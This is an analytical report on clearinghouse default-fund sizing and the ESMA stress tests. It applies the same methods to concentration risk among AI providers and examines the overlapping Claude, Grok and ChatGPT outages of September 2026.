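Member E is the smallest, with less than 7 percent of the margin. If its position is so concentrated that buyers demand a steep discount, and its loss is 80 instead of 35, its shortfall is 60. E's own contribution of 6 to the default fund is used first, and the other four members lose 54 of their 84, or 64 percent. The other members at Nasdaq lost the same share, €107 million of €166 million. The stress test therefore depends on accurate estimates of what it costs to sell each position, and the smallest member's position can be the most expensive to sell.

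Nasdaq's stress tests had come close to the size of the loss. Clarus found in the clearinghouse's disclosures that, in the year to March 2018, Nasdaq estimated the worst shortfall at €94 million for one member and €116 million for two (the Cover-2 amount). Its default fund was larger, at €166 million. But Aas's default alone cost €114 million, so a fund of exactly €116 million would have had €2 million left for a second failure. Past experience would have been a poor guide to how large the fund should be, since the largest actual exposure beyond margin in the same year was €9,000.

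### Two failures out of how many?

Cover-2 sizes a default fund to cover the failure of two members, however many members the clearinghouse has. If eight equal members would each have a shortfall of 10, the fund is 20, or 2.5 per member. With 80 such members the fund is still 20, while the total margin is ten times as large. Bielecki, Cialenco and Feng (2018), in *A Dynamic Model of Central Counterparty Risk*, criticized Cover-2 for this and for two assumptions they found in common practice, that members fail independently and that they are equally creditworthy. They proposed a calculation that tracks changes in each member's credit rating and the links between those changes. In their simulations, which started from eight members trading credit default swaps, their fund kept pace with margin as the clearinghouse grew.

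Even if members fail independently, the chance that several fail in the same crisis depends heavily on how many members there are. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given crisis, the chance of three or more failures is about 1 in 9,000 with ten members and about 1 in 13 with 100.

Covering only the two largest shortfalls is less of a problem where a few members dominate. At Nasdaq's commodities service, the five largest members posted 77 percent of the initial margin, so a fund that could cover the two largest shortfalls would normally also cover many small members failing together, unless one of them held a large, concentrated position.

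The independence assumption is harder to defend, because members lend to one another. *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?* (Poce, Cimini and colleagues, 2016) tested it on the market for Italian government bonds cleared by the clearinghouse CC&G. The researchers estimated from balance sheets how much the members had lent to each other, then simulated the failure of the two members to which CC&G had the largest exposure. In the simulation, lenders to the failed banks lost money, and banks that had borrowed from the failed banks had to replace the cash by selling assets at low prices. These losses weakened other members, whose lenders lost money in turn.

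In a second simulation, they spread a loss of similar total size over all the members. Failures came more slowly, but the final shortfall was similar, at €3.0 billion compared with €3.2 billion after the two big failures.

CC&G's fund of €3.5 billion was enough in both cases, but CC&G had sized it for four failures. The two largest shortfalls used up about half of it, so a fund sized for two would have held less than €2 billion against the €3.2 billion needed. The simulation assumed regulators would not intervene as losses spread, and the researchers had to infer who lent to whom because the real data are private. Some of the researchers worked for CC&G, which had an interest in showing that its fund was adequate, but they mainly criticized the minimum standard, which CC&G had no obvious reason to want raised.

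The autumn of 2018 provides some evidence on independence. The Aas default came while many clearing members' losses were exceeding their margin, according to FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*. At ICE Clear Europe, one member account's losses exceeded its margin by $1.2 billion, nearly 20 times the previous record there. That member paid, and the public heard little about it. If it had failed, ICE would have had to sell a huge position while many possible buyers were short of money.

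John Davidson, president of the Options Clearing Corporation, pointed out that Cover-2 tacitly requires the next several members to have room for the positions of the two largest if those two fail. Capital rules make clearing expensive for banks, and some had been dropping clients. Faruqui, Huang and Takats (2018), in *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets*, argue that supervisors should assess banks and clearinghouses together, because trouble in one can spread to the other and back. European supervisors' tests across all clearinghouses are partly an attempt to do this.

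### Nasdaq's €7 million

Nasdaq's first layer of capital covered 6 percent of the loss. Members would cover the part of any loss between €7 million and €173 million, and Nasdaq's second layer was at risk only above that. European rules set the minimum for the first layer, known as skin in the game, at a quarter of the clearinghouse's own required capital, whatever the size of the default fund. The minimum for all Nasdaq's clearing services together was SEK 129 million. Nasdaq had set aside SEK 145 million and assigned SEK 70 million of it to commodities.

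A clearinghouse with so little to lose may set margins too low. Suppose a charge for large positions would cost it €1.5 million a year in lost fees, because some traders would go elsewhere, and would prevent a €114 million loss that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The charge would save the clearinghouse and its members together an average of €2.3 million a year, more than the lost fees. But with €7 million at stake, the clearinghouse itself would save only €140,000 a year. It would recover the lost fees only if its stake were at least €75 million.

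Real incentives are stronger than this. With the fine and the €20 million it paid to members, the default cost Nasdaq around €50 million, before any damage to its reputation. But most of that came from decisions that others made or that Nasdaq made under pressure afterward, and a manager setting margins on an ordinary day may not anticipate them. Chris Perkins of Citigroup said in 2018 that some clearinghouses had cut initial margin by more than a tenth in a year. Citigroup would have to help cover the resulting losses, so he had a reason to complain. The BIS article also mentions competition as a possible reason for low margins, but does not find that it explains Nasdaq's.

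Clearinghouses have two main objections to putting up more of their own money. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing said that contributing 10 percent of the default fund as the first line of defense would cost his firm two years of profits. Nasdaq's €7 million was about 4 percent of its fund. Terry Duffy, the head of CME Group, thought a large contribution by the clearinghouse could create moral hazard, since members might take more risk if someone else's money would absorb losses before theirs. His argument is weakened by the fact that a failed member's own margin and contribution are always used first. It applies better to the surviving members, who have less reason to watch one another or to bid in an auction if the clearinghouse bears more of the loss. The cost Graulich describes would probably reach members as higher fees, so they would pay for the protection in small amounts in advance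 instead of being billed for it in two days.

### Would a default fund work for AI users?

The five members in the example need a fund of 90. If each had to set aside enough for its own worst scenario, they would need 190 in total. Pooling saves them more than half because the clearinghouse's book is matched, so in any scenario some members gain while others lose, and because the rule assumes that most of the losers can pay.

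Neither reason holds for companies that rely on one AI provider, because a single fault can give each of them its worst loss on the same day. A fund for five such companies would have to hold the full 190, so pooling would save nothing. How closely real cases match this depends on how often different users and different models make the same mistakes.

The method also requires a price for every loss. A clearinghouse revalues each contract daily, so it can run a stress test by repeating the calculation with worse prices. An AI outage can be valued in a similar way, by multiplying the hours lost by what an hour costs the customer. A wrong answer is much harder to value. A law firm may learn years later that a model missed a clause in a contract, and then have to argue over whether the model or the lawyer was at fault. A fund that pays within days could cover outages, but disputes over wrong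 answers would probably end up in court.

A clearinghouse can also control who joins, and Finansinspektionen expected Nasdaq Clearing to ensure that each member had enough resources for the risk it brought. AI providers sell to almost anyone, and they can see a customer's requests but not what depends on the answers. A provider could still copy part of the Swedish remedy. It could ask customers in hospitals or power grids to show once a year that they can keep working without the model, and limit their use until they do. A working fallback would act like margin, because it absorbs the first loss where the risk arises. But a provider earns more when customers use more, so it would have the same reason to be lenient as a clearinghouse that earns fees on each trade.

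Exposure limits would do little about the provider's own failures, which are the main danger. A default fund covering those failures would need the providers themselves as members, each promising to help if another failed. AI companies might not pay into such a fund, and there are few of them. If the two largest members, Anthropic and OpenAI, both failed, Google and a few smaller firms would have to serve nearly everyone. This market has almost no equivalent of Davidson's fourth to tenth members, the ones with room to absorb the positions.

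## Europe's stress tests of clearinghouses, and what the same test would ask of AI providers

A clearinghouse stress-tests its default fund every day, but only against its own members and contracts. If a failing bank belongs to six clearinghouses, none of the six daily tests measures the combined damage, so the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, runs a joint test. ESMA (2026) published the framework for its sixth joint test on April 30. The test covers 16 clearinghouses, 14 in the EU and two in Britain, and uses the positions they held on March 27, 2026. The results are due in early 2027.

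### Who fails, and how far prices move

The test always combines failed members with a jump in prices, because a clearinghouse is in danger only when both happen at once. ESMA (2024) explained this in answers to questions about the previous test. If every member keeps paying margin, the clearinghouse has a matched book however much prices move. If a member fails in a calm market, its own collateral should cover the cost of replacing its contracts.

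The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, wrote the market scenario. In its *Adverse scenario for the European Securities and Market Authority's 2026 central counterparty* (2026), wars and trade disputes disrupt energy supplies, commodity prices jump, and share prices then fall abruptly, most of all in AI and technology. The starting shocks to oil prices, share prices and share-price volatility are of a size expected about once in 30 years. The ESRB derives the other price changes from how markets have moved together since 2005. The 2026 test therefore includes AI as an overvalued investment but does not cover the failure of an AI supplier.

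ESMA assumes that the members fail over the weekend, after making all of Friday's payments, and that prices jump at once. It counts only the margin that members had to post, since a member in trouble would probably have withdrawn anything extra. It then runs the defaults in two ways, both of which assume that a whole corporate group fails together, such as a bank and its subsidiaries.

One run applies the Cover-2 standard with the same price shocks for everyone, picking the worst pair of groups separately for each clearinghouse. Suppose the failures of banks A and B would cost clearinghouse X the most, while those of C and D would cost clearinghouse Y the most. The run then has A and B fail only at X, and C and D only at Y, so it does not test how any one bank's failure would affect the whole system.

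In the other run, ESMA picks a single pair of banks and assumes that both fail at all 16 clearinghouses. This shows whether two banks could endanger several clearinghouses on the same day. It can miss a weakness at a clearinghouse where that pair does little business, so ESMA needs both runs.

### Selling costs and collateral that fails with its owner

If ESMA applied only the price shocks, it would be assuming that a clearinghouse can sell a failed member's contracts at the market price. Nasdaq Clearing could not do that in 2018. ESMA also adds a separate cost for large positions. It asks each clearinghouse to estimate the cost, just after a big default, of trading half a day's, one day's, two days' and five days' normal volume, and combines the estimates into common tables for each type of contract.

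For example, suppose normal volume in a contract is €200 million a day, and that selling two days' volume costs 3 percent of its value, three days' 4 percent and five days' 6 percent. A failed member with €400 million to sell would cost the clearinghouse €12 million, and another with €600 million would cost it €24 million. If both fail together, the clearinghouse has to sell €1 billion, or five days' volume, which costs €60 million rather than the €36 million found by pricing the two positions separately. ESMA prices the combined position and also looks at sales of the same contract at several clearinghouses, which catches positions that a trader has split among them to reduce its margin.

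Wrong-way risk arises when a failed bank has posted the other failed bank's bonds as collateral, because those bonds lose value just when the clearinghouse needs to sell them. It can also arise in the cleared trades themselves, for instance when a failed member had promised to buy shares in its own parent company.

### Raising the pressure until the money runs out

An ordinary stress test checks whether a clearinghouse has enough money to cover a chosen disaster, while a reverse stress test makes the disaster worse until the money runs out. In the 2026 exercise, ESMA will assume that up to five groups fail, multiply the price shocks by 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and raise selling costs. It will also reverse every price shock, because a clearinghouse that is safe when gas prices jump may not be when they collapse.

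The newest part of the test covers losses beyond the default fund. ESMA will simulate recovery in three scenarios. In one, four or five groups fail on the same day, with price shocks 1.5 to 2 times those in the normal scenario. In another, a thief breaks into the clearinghouse's systems and diverts all the variation margin from the first collection after the price shock. The clearinghouse finds the weakness but doesn't recover the money, its insurance doesn't pay in time, and its parent company gives no help. In the third, the clearinghouse loses money on its own investments.

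Each clearinghouse must report which recovery measures it would use and in what order. ESMA will then add up what each surviving group would pay across all the clearinghouses. A bank might easily afford one cash call but not six on the same morning, a problem that a single clearinghouse's plan cannot show.

The authorities' resolution plans are secret, so ESMA simulates only the start of resolution, assuming one more cash call to surviving members. It will publish only combined, anonymous results for recovery and resolution.

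### What the 2024 results showed

ESMA (2024) ran the fifth test on positions from December 2022 and March 2023. In the main scenario, no clearinghouse ran out of prefunded money. The worst-hit clearinghouse used 27 percent of its default fund and similar resources on the December date and 42 percent on the March date. Every clearinghouse stayed below 50 percent even when selling costs and wrong-way risk were added. When the same two groups failed at every clearinghouse on the December date, none used as much as 10 percent.

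In the reverse test, the size of the price shocks mattered more than the number of failures. With the basic shocks, even five failed groups did not exhaust the money at any clearinghouse. With two failed groups, the first shortfall appeared when the shocks were 50 percent larger and ESMA included selling costs. With more failures, shortfalls began when the shocks were 20 percent larger, a narrower margin than the main result suggests.

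Selling costs were the weaker point. The table compares ESMA's estimate of the cost of selling members' large positions with the extra margin clearinghouses collected to cover it. The totals cover all members, who would not all fail together, so they measure how well clearinghouses charge for the risk, not what a crisis would cost.

| Type of contract | Estimated selling cost (€ billion) | Extra margin collected (€ billion) |
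|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate derivatives | 33 | 41 |
| Bonds | 11 | 16 |
| Commodity derivatives | 9 | 6 |
| Shares and share derivatives | 4 | 9 |

Commodities were the exception, with the largest gaps at ICE Clear Europe (€4.4 billion) and European Commodity Clearing (€1.2 billion), mostly in energy. Nasdaq Clearing had charged the power trader Aas nothing extra for the size of his positions, but it now collected more than the estimated cost on its commodity contracts. Three smaller clearinghouses reported no extra charge for size.

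Differences in method may explain some of the gap. ESMA adds up the cost of selling each product separately, while clearinghouses often assume that they can offset related products against each other. Which approach is right depends on whether the usual relationship between two prices holds in a crisis, and Aas defaulted when one such relationship broke down. The estimates are also very uncertain. For the bonds that two models could both price, one model estimated the selling cost at €4.3 billion and the other at €9.9 billion.

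The test date also helped. The energy crisis had raised the margin that clearinghouses' models required, from €392 billion in March 2021 to €612 billion two years later. ESMA warned that the findings could reverse in calmer times, when margins fall. British results have a similar weakness. The Bank of England's *2024 CCP Supervisory Stress Test* notes that the default fund for the London Metal Exchange had shrunk since 2023 and grew again after the test date. Stress test results reflect conditions on the dates chosen, and the 2026 exercise will use a single day.

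### What the test leaves out

The test's most doubtful assumption for a real crisis is that the first failures cause no others. ESMA fixes the price shocks and the list of failed groups in advance, and it admits that knock-on effects matter more as scenarios become more extreme. In the simulation of Italian bond clearing by Poce and colleagues, such effects nearly doubled the money needed. ESMA also leaves out the auctions in which clearinghouses sell failed members' positions. It has paused its cash test for 2026, although Chicago's trouble in 1987 was largely a shortage of cash. In the fifth test, when ESMA doubled the flows in its cash scenario, only two clearinghouses ran short, and only slightly.

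For the comparison with AI, the main gap in these tests is operational failure, meaning software faults, supplier outages and human error. ESMA has examined it only once, in its fourth test, using records of 330 incidents at 14 clearinghouses over about five years (ESMA, 2022). More than half lasted longer than clearinghouses' two-hour target. Outside suppliers caused 87 percent of the longer incidents that stopped clearing or settlement, compared with 61 percent of the shorter ones.

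ESMA then mapped 295 critical suppliers, 56 of which served more than one clearinghouse. It also asked each clearinghouse what would happen if a given supplier stopped, and whether its backup would help. All 14 clearinghouses depended on the same piece of financial infrastructure, and its failure would have caused serious trouble at about three quarters of them. The others had a working substitute.

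Real outages broadly matched the map. On four occasions in the five years, a supplier's fault hit two clearinghouses on the same day. In one case, a telecommunications company serving three clearinghouses failed, and the one with a duplicate connection was unaffected. In the records, duplicate suppliers generally worked well, while the evidence on clearinghouses' internal workarounds was mixed. This evidence is modest because there were few shared outages, but it comes from real failures rather than a model.

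ESMA dropped this work from the 2026 test. It excludes operational losses, apart from the theft scenario, because it finds them too hard to model. Regulators handle them separately, through resilience rules for technology suppliers and drills. In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses around the world practiced handling the failure of a fictional member they all shared. ESMA (2026) and the other authorities that guided the drill want the next one to test porting more realistically and perhaps to include a common market crisis.

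### An illustrative test for AI providers

ESMA simulates the loss of clearing members and checks whether the remaining money is enough. A test for AI would be closer to the 2022 supplier exercise, because it would measure whether enough computing capacity remained after the loss of some providers. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Four providers carry 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of use. Each has spare capacity equal to 15 percent of its own use, or 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 units. If the largest provider fails, 40 units of work must move to other providers, which can take 9, leaving 31 unserved. If the two largest fail, 70 units must move and the remaining two providers can take 4.5, leaving 65.5 unserved.

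In general, if the failed providers carried *F* of the 100 units and everyone's spare capacity is a fraction *s* of use, the unserved work is

*F* − *s* × (100 − *F*),

or zero if this is negative. A reverse test asks how much spare capacity would bring the result to zero, which is *F* / (100 − *F*).

| Providers that fail | Unserved with 15% spare | Unserved with 30% spare | Spare needed to serve everyone |
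|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 10 units | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| The one with 20 units | 8 | 0 | 25% |
| The one with 30 units | 19.5 | 9 | 43% |
| The one with 40 units | 31 | 22 | 67% |
| The two largest | 65.5 | 61 | 233% |

With 15 percent spare capacity, the market could absorb only the loss of its smallest provider. Doubling the spare capacity would help little against the loss of the largest, because the survivors are too small to take over its work. Ten equal providers with 15 percent spare could cover the loss of any one of them. A Cover-2 rule, which requires enough capacity to withstand the loss of the two largest providers, makes little sense in a market this concentrated, because no company would keep spare capacity equal to 233 percent of its normal load. A rule for one failure might be affordable if providers could divert machines from work that can wait, such as training new models.

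The rest of ESMA's method carries over with some changes:

- **A shock at the same time.** A clearinghouse needs both a failure and a price move to be in danger, but AI users need only the failure. A rise in demand makes it worse. If every customer wants 10 percent more on the day the largest provider fails, the unserved work grows from 31 units to 41.
- **The worst case for each group of users.** ESMA's separate runs for each clearinghouse would become separate runs for hospitals, banks or power companies. Hospitals might depend mostly on the provider with 20 units, and a test that removed only the largest would miss them.
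- **The cost of moving.** Customers need a tested backup before they can use another provider's spare machines. If only a tenth of the failed provider's work can move in time, 4 units find a home and 36 don't, while 5 units of spare capacity stand idle. Spare capacity becomes the limit only once 22.5 percent of the work can move.
- **Wrong-way risk.** Suppose the second-largest provider runs a third of its machines in the data center whose failure stopped the largest. Its capacity falls from 34.5 units to 23, and it can't even serve its own customers. The unserved work rises to 42.5 units.
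- **Recovery.** With the largest provider gone, 69 units of capacity remain for 100 units of work. Providers would have to say in advance whose work stops first, as clearinghouses must tell ESMA the order of their recovery measures. The test could then check whether 31 units of the work could really wait.

The wrong-way case is already a practical problem. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* advises companies to trace the cloud, network and login services behind two models before treating them as independent. It also advises testing the backup on real work and keeping its contract and capacity active. For some tasks, a queue, a smaller model or a manual process may be enough, which would reduce the backup capacity needed in the test.

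Spare capacity is only part of the problem, because the example assumes that a failed provider stops and that everyone notices. If a provider keeps running but gives wrong answers, no capacity is lost, so the test does not detect the failure. A test for this kind of failure would have to measure how often different models make the same mistake.

### The missing data

ESMA can demand its data by law. Clearinghouses have nine weeks to report account-level positions, trading volumes, selling costs and recovery rules, and supervisors spend about two months checking the answers. Even so, ESMA relies mostly on what the clearinghouses report about themselves. An AI test would need at least this much:

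| Data | What is public |
|---|---|
| How much work each provider carries | Partial, from spending surveys and the traffic of one marketplace |
| Spare capacity at the busiest hour | Apparently nothing |
| Which customers have a tested backup, and how fast they can switch | Apparently nothing beyond scattered surveys |
| Which data centers and networks the providers share | Partial, from announced contracts, without the share of work in each |
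| Whose work a provider would stop first | Apparently nothing complete |

Spare capacity is the most important figure and probably the hardest to get. A provider that published it would show rivals how well its business was doing and show attackers how much extra traffic would overload it. An annual average would also mislead, because spare capacity changes by the hour and what is free at night can't help customers who need it at midday.

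Researchers have run into the same lack of data. In *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2026) built an index of the industry's exposure to shortages of chips, energy, talent, capital or data, and had to work around what they called "extreme data opacity". Financial regulators have little more information. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) described their monitoring as at an early stage, and Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that reliance on outside suppliers was among the hardest things to track.

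Clearing offers a partial answer to the secrecy problem. The 2022 supplier map hid the names of the clearinghouses and their suppliers but showed how many clearinghouses depended on the same supplier. A regulator could likewise collect AI providers' figures in confidence and publish only the unserved share. It would first have to settle on definitions. In the telecommunications outage, one clearinghouse reported about six hours of trouble and the other about 13. ESMA also could not tell whether a rise in recorded incidents was real or came from better reporting. A "unit of use" is even harder to define for AI, because two models may need very different amounts of computing for the same question.

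In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of Britain's financial system (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach, but its deputy governor, Breeden, agreed that such tests were valuable (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing, and studying with foreign authorities whether AI trading agents might all sell at once. It would also repeat its survey of AI use in finance during 2026.

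These plans start from the banks. They could show whether a bank would keep working if its AI supplier stopped, and the survey could reveal how many banks share a supplier. A bank can name its backup provider, but it can't know how many other customers have named the same one or whether that provider could serve them all.

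## The AI outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages at the same time. They belong to competing companies (Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI), so a business that relied on one might well have chosen another as its backup. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*, for the news site Axios, that outages of a single service are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

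The Pacific times in the table come from the companies' statements and status pages, as reported by WIRED and in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Began | Ended | Duration | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:05 | 3 h 35 min | An outage at its Memphis data center |
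| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17 | 34 min | A "routing error" |

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI counted 34 minutes from the start of the fault to the fix at 8:17. But on its status page it opened the incident at 7:58, reported at 8:50 that it had applied a remedy, and closed the incident at 9:55, according to *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of the page by the monitoring service Pulsetic. Ticong (2026) compared the incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That assumes ChatGPT was still faulty when Claude recovered at 9:16. If the 8:17 fix worked for everyone, the overlap was 34 minutes.

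Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini. Google did not confirm an outage, and the incident history for its cloud service showed none that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

### What the companies confirmed

Many people first suspected a cloud or network company that all three providers used. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, told the trade publication ITPro that its services were running normally and that any report to the contrary was wrong (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). Microsoft's public dashboard showed no broad failure of Azure, its cloud service, and Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages. This makes a large public cloud failure unlikely, but CircleID points out that the providers could share a supplier that does not appear on any public status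 page.

SpaceXAI gave the most specific account. It apologized for the Memphis outage to Grok users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its machines, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not name the partners or explain what had failed. Anthropic reported on its status page that it had found the cause and deployed a fix, but it declined to comment to WIRED.

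The confirmed facts are that three services had overlapping outages and that a data center failure in Memphis affected Grok and at least one outside customer. It is an inference that Anthropic was one of those customers, and a weaker inference that ChatGPT failed because of the other two outages.

### A data center rented from a rival

The first inference is based on Anthropic's agreement in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. The deal covers more than 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total.

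The deal later grew, and in its October prospectus Anthropic disclosed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of those agreements date from after the outage, so that total is a poor measure of what Anthropic was using on September 3.

Anthropic thus depends on a direct competitor for a service it cannot quickly replace, much as clearinghouses depend on the same few banks as members, lenders and custodians. Under the original terms, either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, and Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Under the amended terms, SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the supply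 could therefore end before most of the planned replacement capacity arrives. PitchBook estimated, based on the original deal, that an emergency move to other machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Several details are consistent with the Memphis failure having caused Claude's outage, but none proves it. Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a machine-written summary by the monitoring service IsDown, reports that Claude users received 529 errors, which mean "overloaded". A provider that lost part of its computing capacity would produce such errors. For example, if Anthropic was using 90 percent of its capacity and Memphis supplied a fifth of the total, losing Memphis would leave enough capacity for only 80 of every 90 requests, and about one in nine would fail. But a fault in Anthropic's own software could also have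 reduced its capacity.

Claude's recovery, 49 minutes before Grok's, is just as ambiguous. Anthropic also rents machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its software spreads work across these suppliers. Anthropic could have moved Claude's work away from Memphis while Grok was still down, or fixed an unrelated fault.

SpaceXAI did not specify which of its buildings failed. If Anthropic had taken over all of Colossus 1 by September, Grok must have been running elsewhere, and a single fault would have had to affect both places. The failure may instead have been at a second site, Colossus II. A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison reproduced, covers capacity for Anthropic at both sites. Without confirmation from Anthropic or SpaceX, the Memphis explanation for Claude's outage is plausible but not established.

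### How rivals can fail together

Two competing providers can fail together because they share a supplier, or because one fails and its customers overload the other. Either would defeat a backup plan. A customer can avoid a shared supplier by choosing providers that run on different machines, but only spare capacity protects against overload.

A supplier's fault can disrupt an AI provider. On July 23, 2026, an infrastructure company's mistake during network maintenance disrupted OpenAI's services for nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). The supplier's automatic defenses against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. For the September 3 outages, there is moderate evidence of a shared supplier for Claude and Grok, given the lease and the apology, but almost no evidence for ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and neither the company nor the press linked it to Memphis.

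The evidence for overload that day is weaker. ITPro reported that some users on the social network X suggested people had moved to ChatGPT after Claude and Grok failed. The timing is consistent with this, because ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), another machine-written summary, reported that ChatGPT users encountered missing pages and failed logins, which fit a routing fault better than a surge of new users. There is no good evidence from earlier outages either. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reported that rivals were busier during a ChatGPT outage in June, but it gave no source or figures.

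Still, a surge in demand can expose faults that are harmless on an ordinary day, so a routing error does not rule out overload as a contributing cause. OpenAI has described two incidents in which a disruption led to overload within its own systems. In July, cloud maintenance made a regional database unavailable, and the region's remaining capacity could not carry the work. The automatic switch did not move enough traffic elsewhere, so engineers had to move it by hand. In the other incident, a brief fault overloaded the login system, and automatic retries made the overload worse.

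Retries can turn a small excess of demand into a large one. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and 110 arrive. It refuses some of them, and the customers' software sends each refused request again, up to three more times. If *f* is the share of attempts that the service refuses, a request fails for good only when all four attempts fail, which happens with probability *f*⁴. The service still completes 100 of the 110 original requests, so

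110 × (1 − *f*⁴) = 100,

and *f* is about 0.55. The service must then receive about 222 attempts a second to complete 100, so a 10 percent excess of demand has more than doubled the traffic. This calculation is generous, since it assumes that refusing a request takes no effort. Programmers can limit the damage by making software wait longer before each new attempt.

The remaining explanation is coincidence. Suppose each of the three services has a three-hour outage every ten days on average, independently of the others. If outages are equally likely at any hour, all three would be down together about once in 58 years. If outages happen only during some 2,500 working hours a year, when demand is high and engineers make changes, all three would be down together about once in five years.

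The overlap of the outages that morning would be much less surprising if Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. They were down together for 2 hours and 46 minutes, and the chance that a ChatGPT outage would overlap such a period is about 2 percent if outages come at any hour, or 8 percent if they come only in working hours. The chance would be higher in a bad week, such as the one in late July when OpenAI had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). These percentages rest on an invented outage rate, but the comparison favors a mixed explanation, in which Claude and Grok failed for one reason and ChatGPT for another.

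### Six disruption days, then 51

Ookla, the company that runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, has counted how often AI services have serious trouble. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a summary of its report, gives six high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The count covers four services in the United States:

| Service | High-disruption days, January to March 2026 |
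|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

Ookla calls a day highly disrupted when users file more than ten times the service's median number of daily reports. Using the median corrects for size, because popular services get more complaints on any day, but it works badly for a service that is growing fast. If Claude's median comes mostly from months when it had few users, a tenfold rise in users could make an ordinary day count as highly disrupted. In March 2026 Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day, three times its February figure, and some of that increase must reflect new users. ChatGPT has a high median, so it takes far more complaints to reach the threshold.

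The 51 days are also a sum over four services, so two services failing on the same day count as two. The total does not show how often rivals fail together, which a customer with a backup needs to know. It also does not show how long an outage lasted or how much work it stopped. It excludes Grok and relies on user complaints, so it may miss failed requests between companies' software. Claude's reliability probably did worsen as demand exceeded its capacity, as Ookla also concludes, but the jump from six to 51 overstates how much less reliable AI services became.

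Ookla also found that many AI disruptions began at cloud companies. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on October 20, 2025, led to more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and a fault at Microsoft's on October 29 led to nearly 96,000. The danger of relying on a shared supplier was therefore known before the Memphis outage.

### What the morning cost

No one appears to have published a measured loss from the September outages. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm as economic, but software generated the label and it comes without a figure. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that such outages can lead to lost sales, delayed decisions and idle staff, but he was speaking generally and did not estimate the losses from these outages.

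The direct cost to Anthropic was small. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $5.3 million an hour. If all revenue had stopped for 2 hours and 53 minutes, the company would have lost roughly $15 million at that rate, or perhaps two or three times as much given that the business was growing and the day was a busy weekday. The actual loss was probably smaller, because subscribers had already paid and only some models failed.

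The losses of a typical customer were probably small too. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, a three-hour outage would on average interrupt less than seven minutes of that use, and most people can write an email themselves or wait until the service returns. This supports the view that short outages are only a nuisance for most customers. The 1 percent of businesses that supply most of the AI companies' revenue could lose more, especially if they run agents that work for hours without supervision. For them, a lost morning could mean abandoned tasks and a team of programmers with little to do.

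Customers seem to have been able to switch providers that day, at least if they had prepared. Google recorded no Gemini outage. OpenAI's statement mentioned only ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so companies that used its models through the API may have had a working backup all morning. However, IsDown's summary lists the API among the affected services. Even a customer with only Claude and ChatGPT would have been without both for just 34 to 93 minutes. Ticong accepts that customers can often work around one provider's outage.

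The threat of losing customers should also push providers to be reliable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. That pressure may weaken because the company is offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These customers can still send work elsewhere in an emergency, but they have to pay for both.

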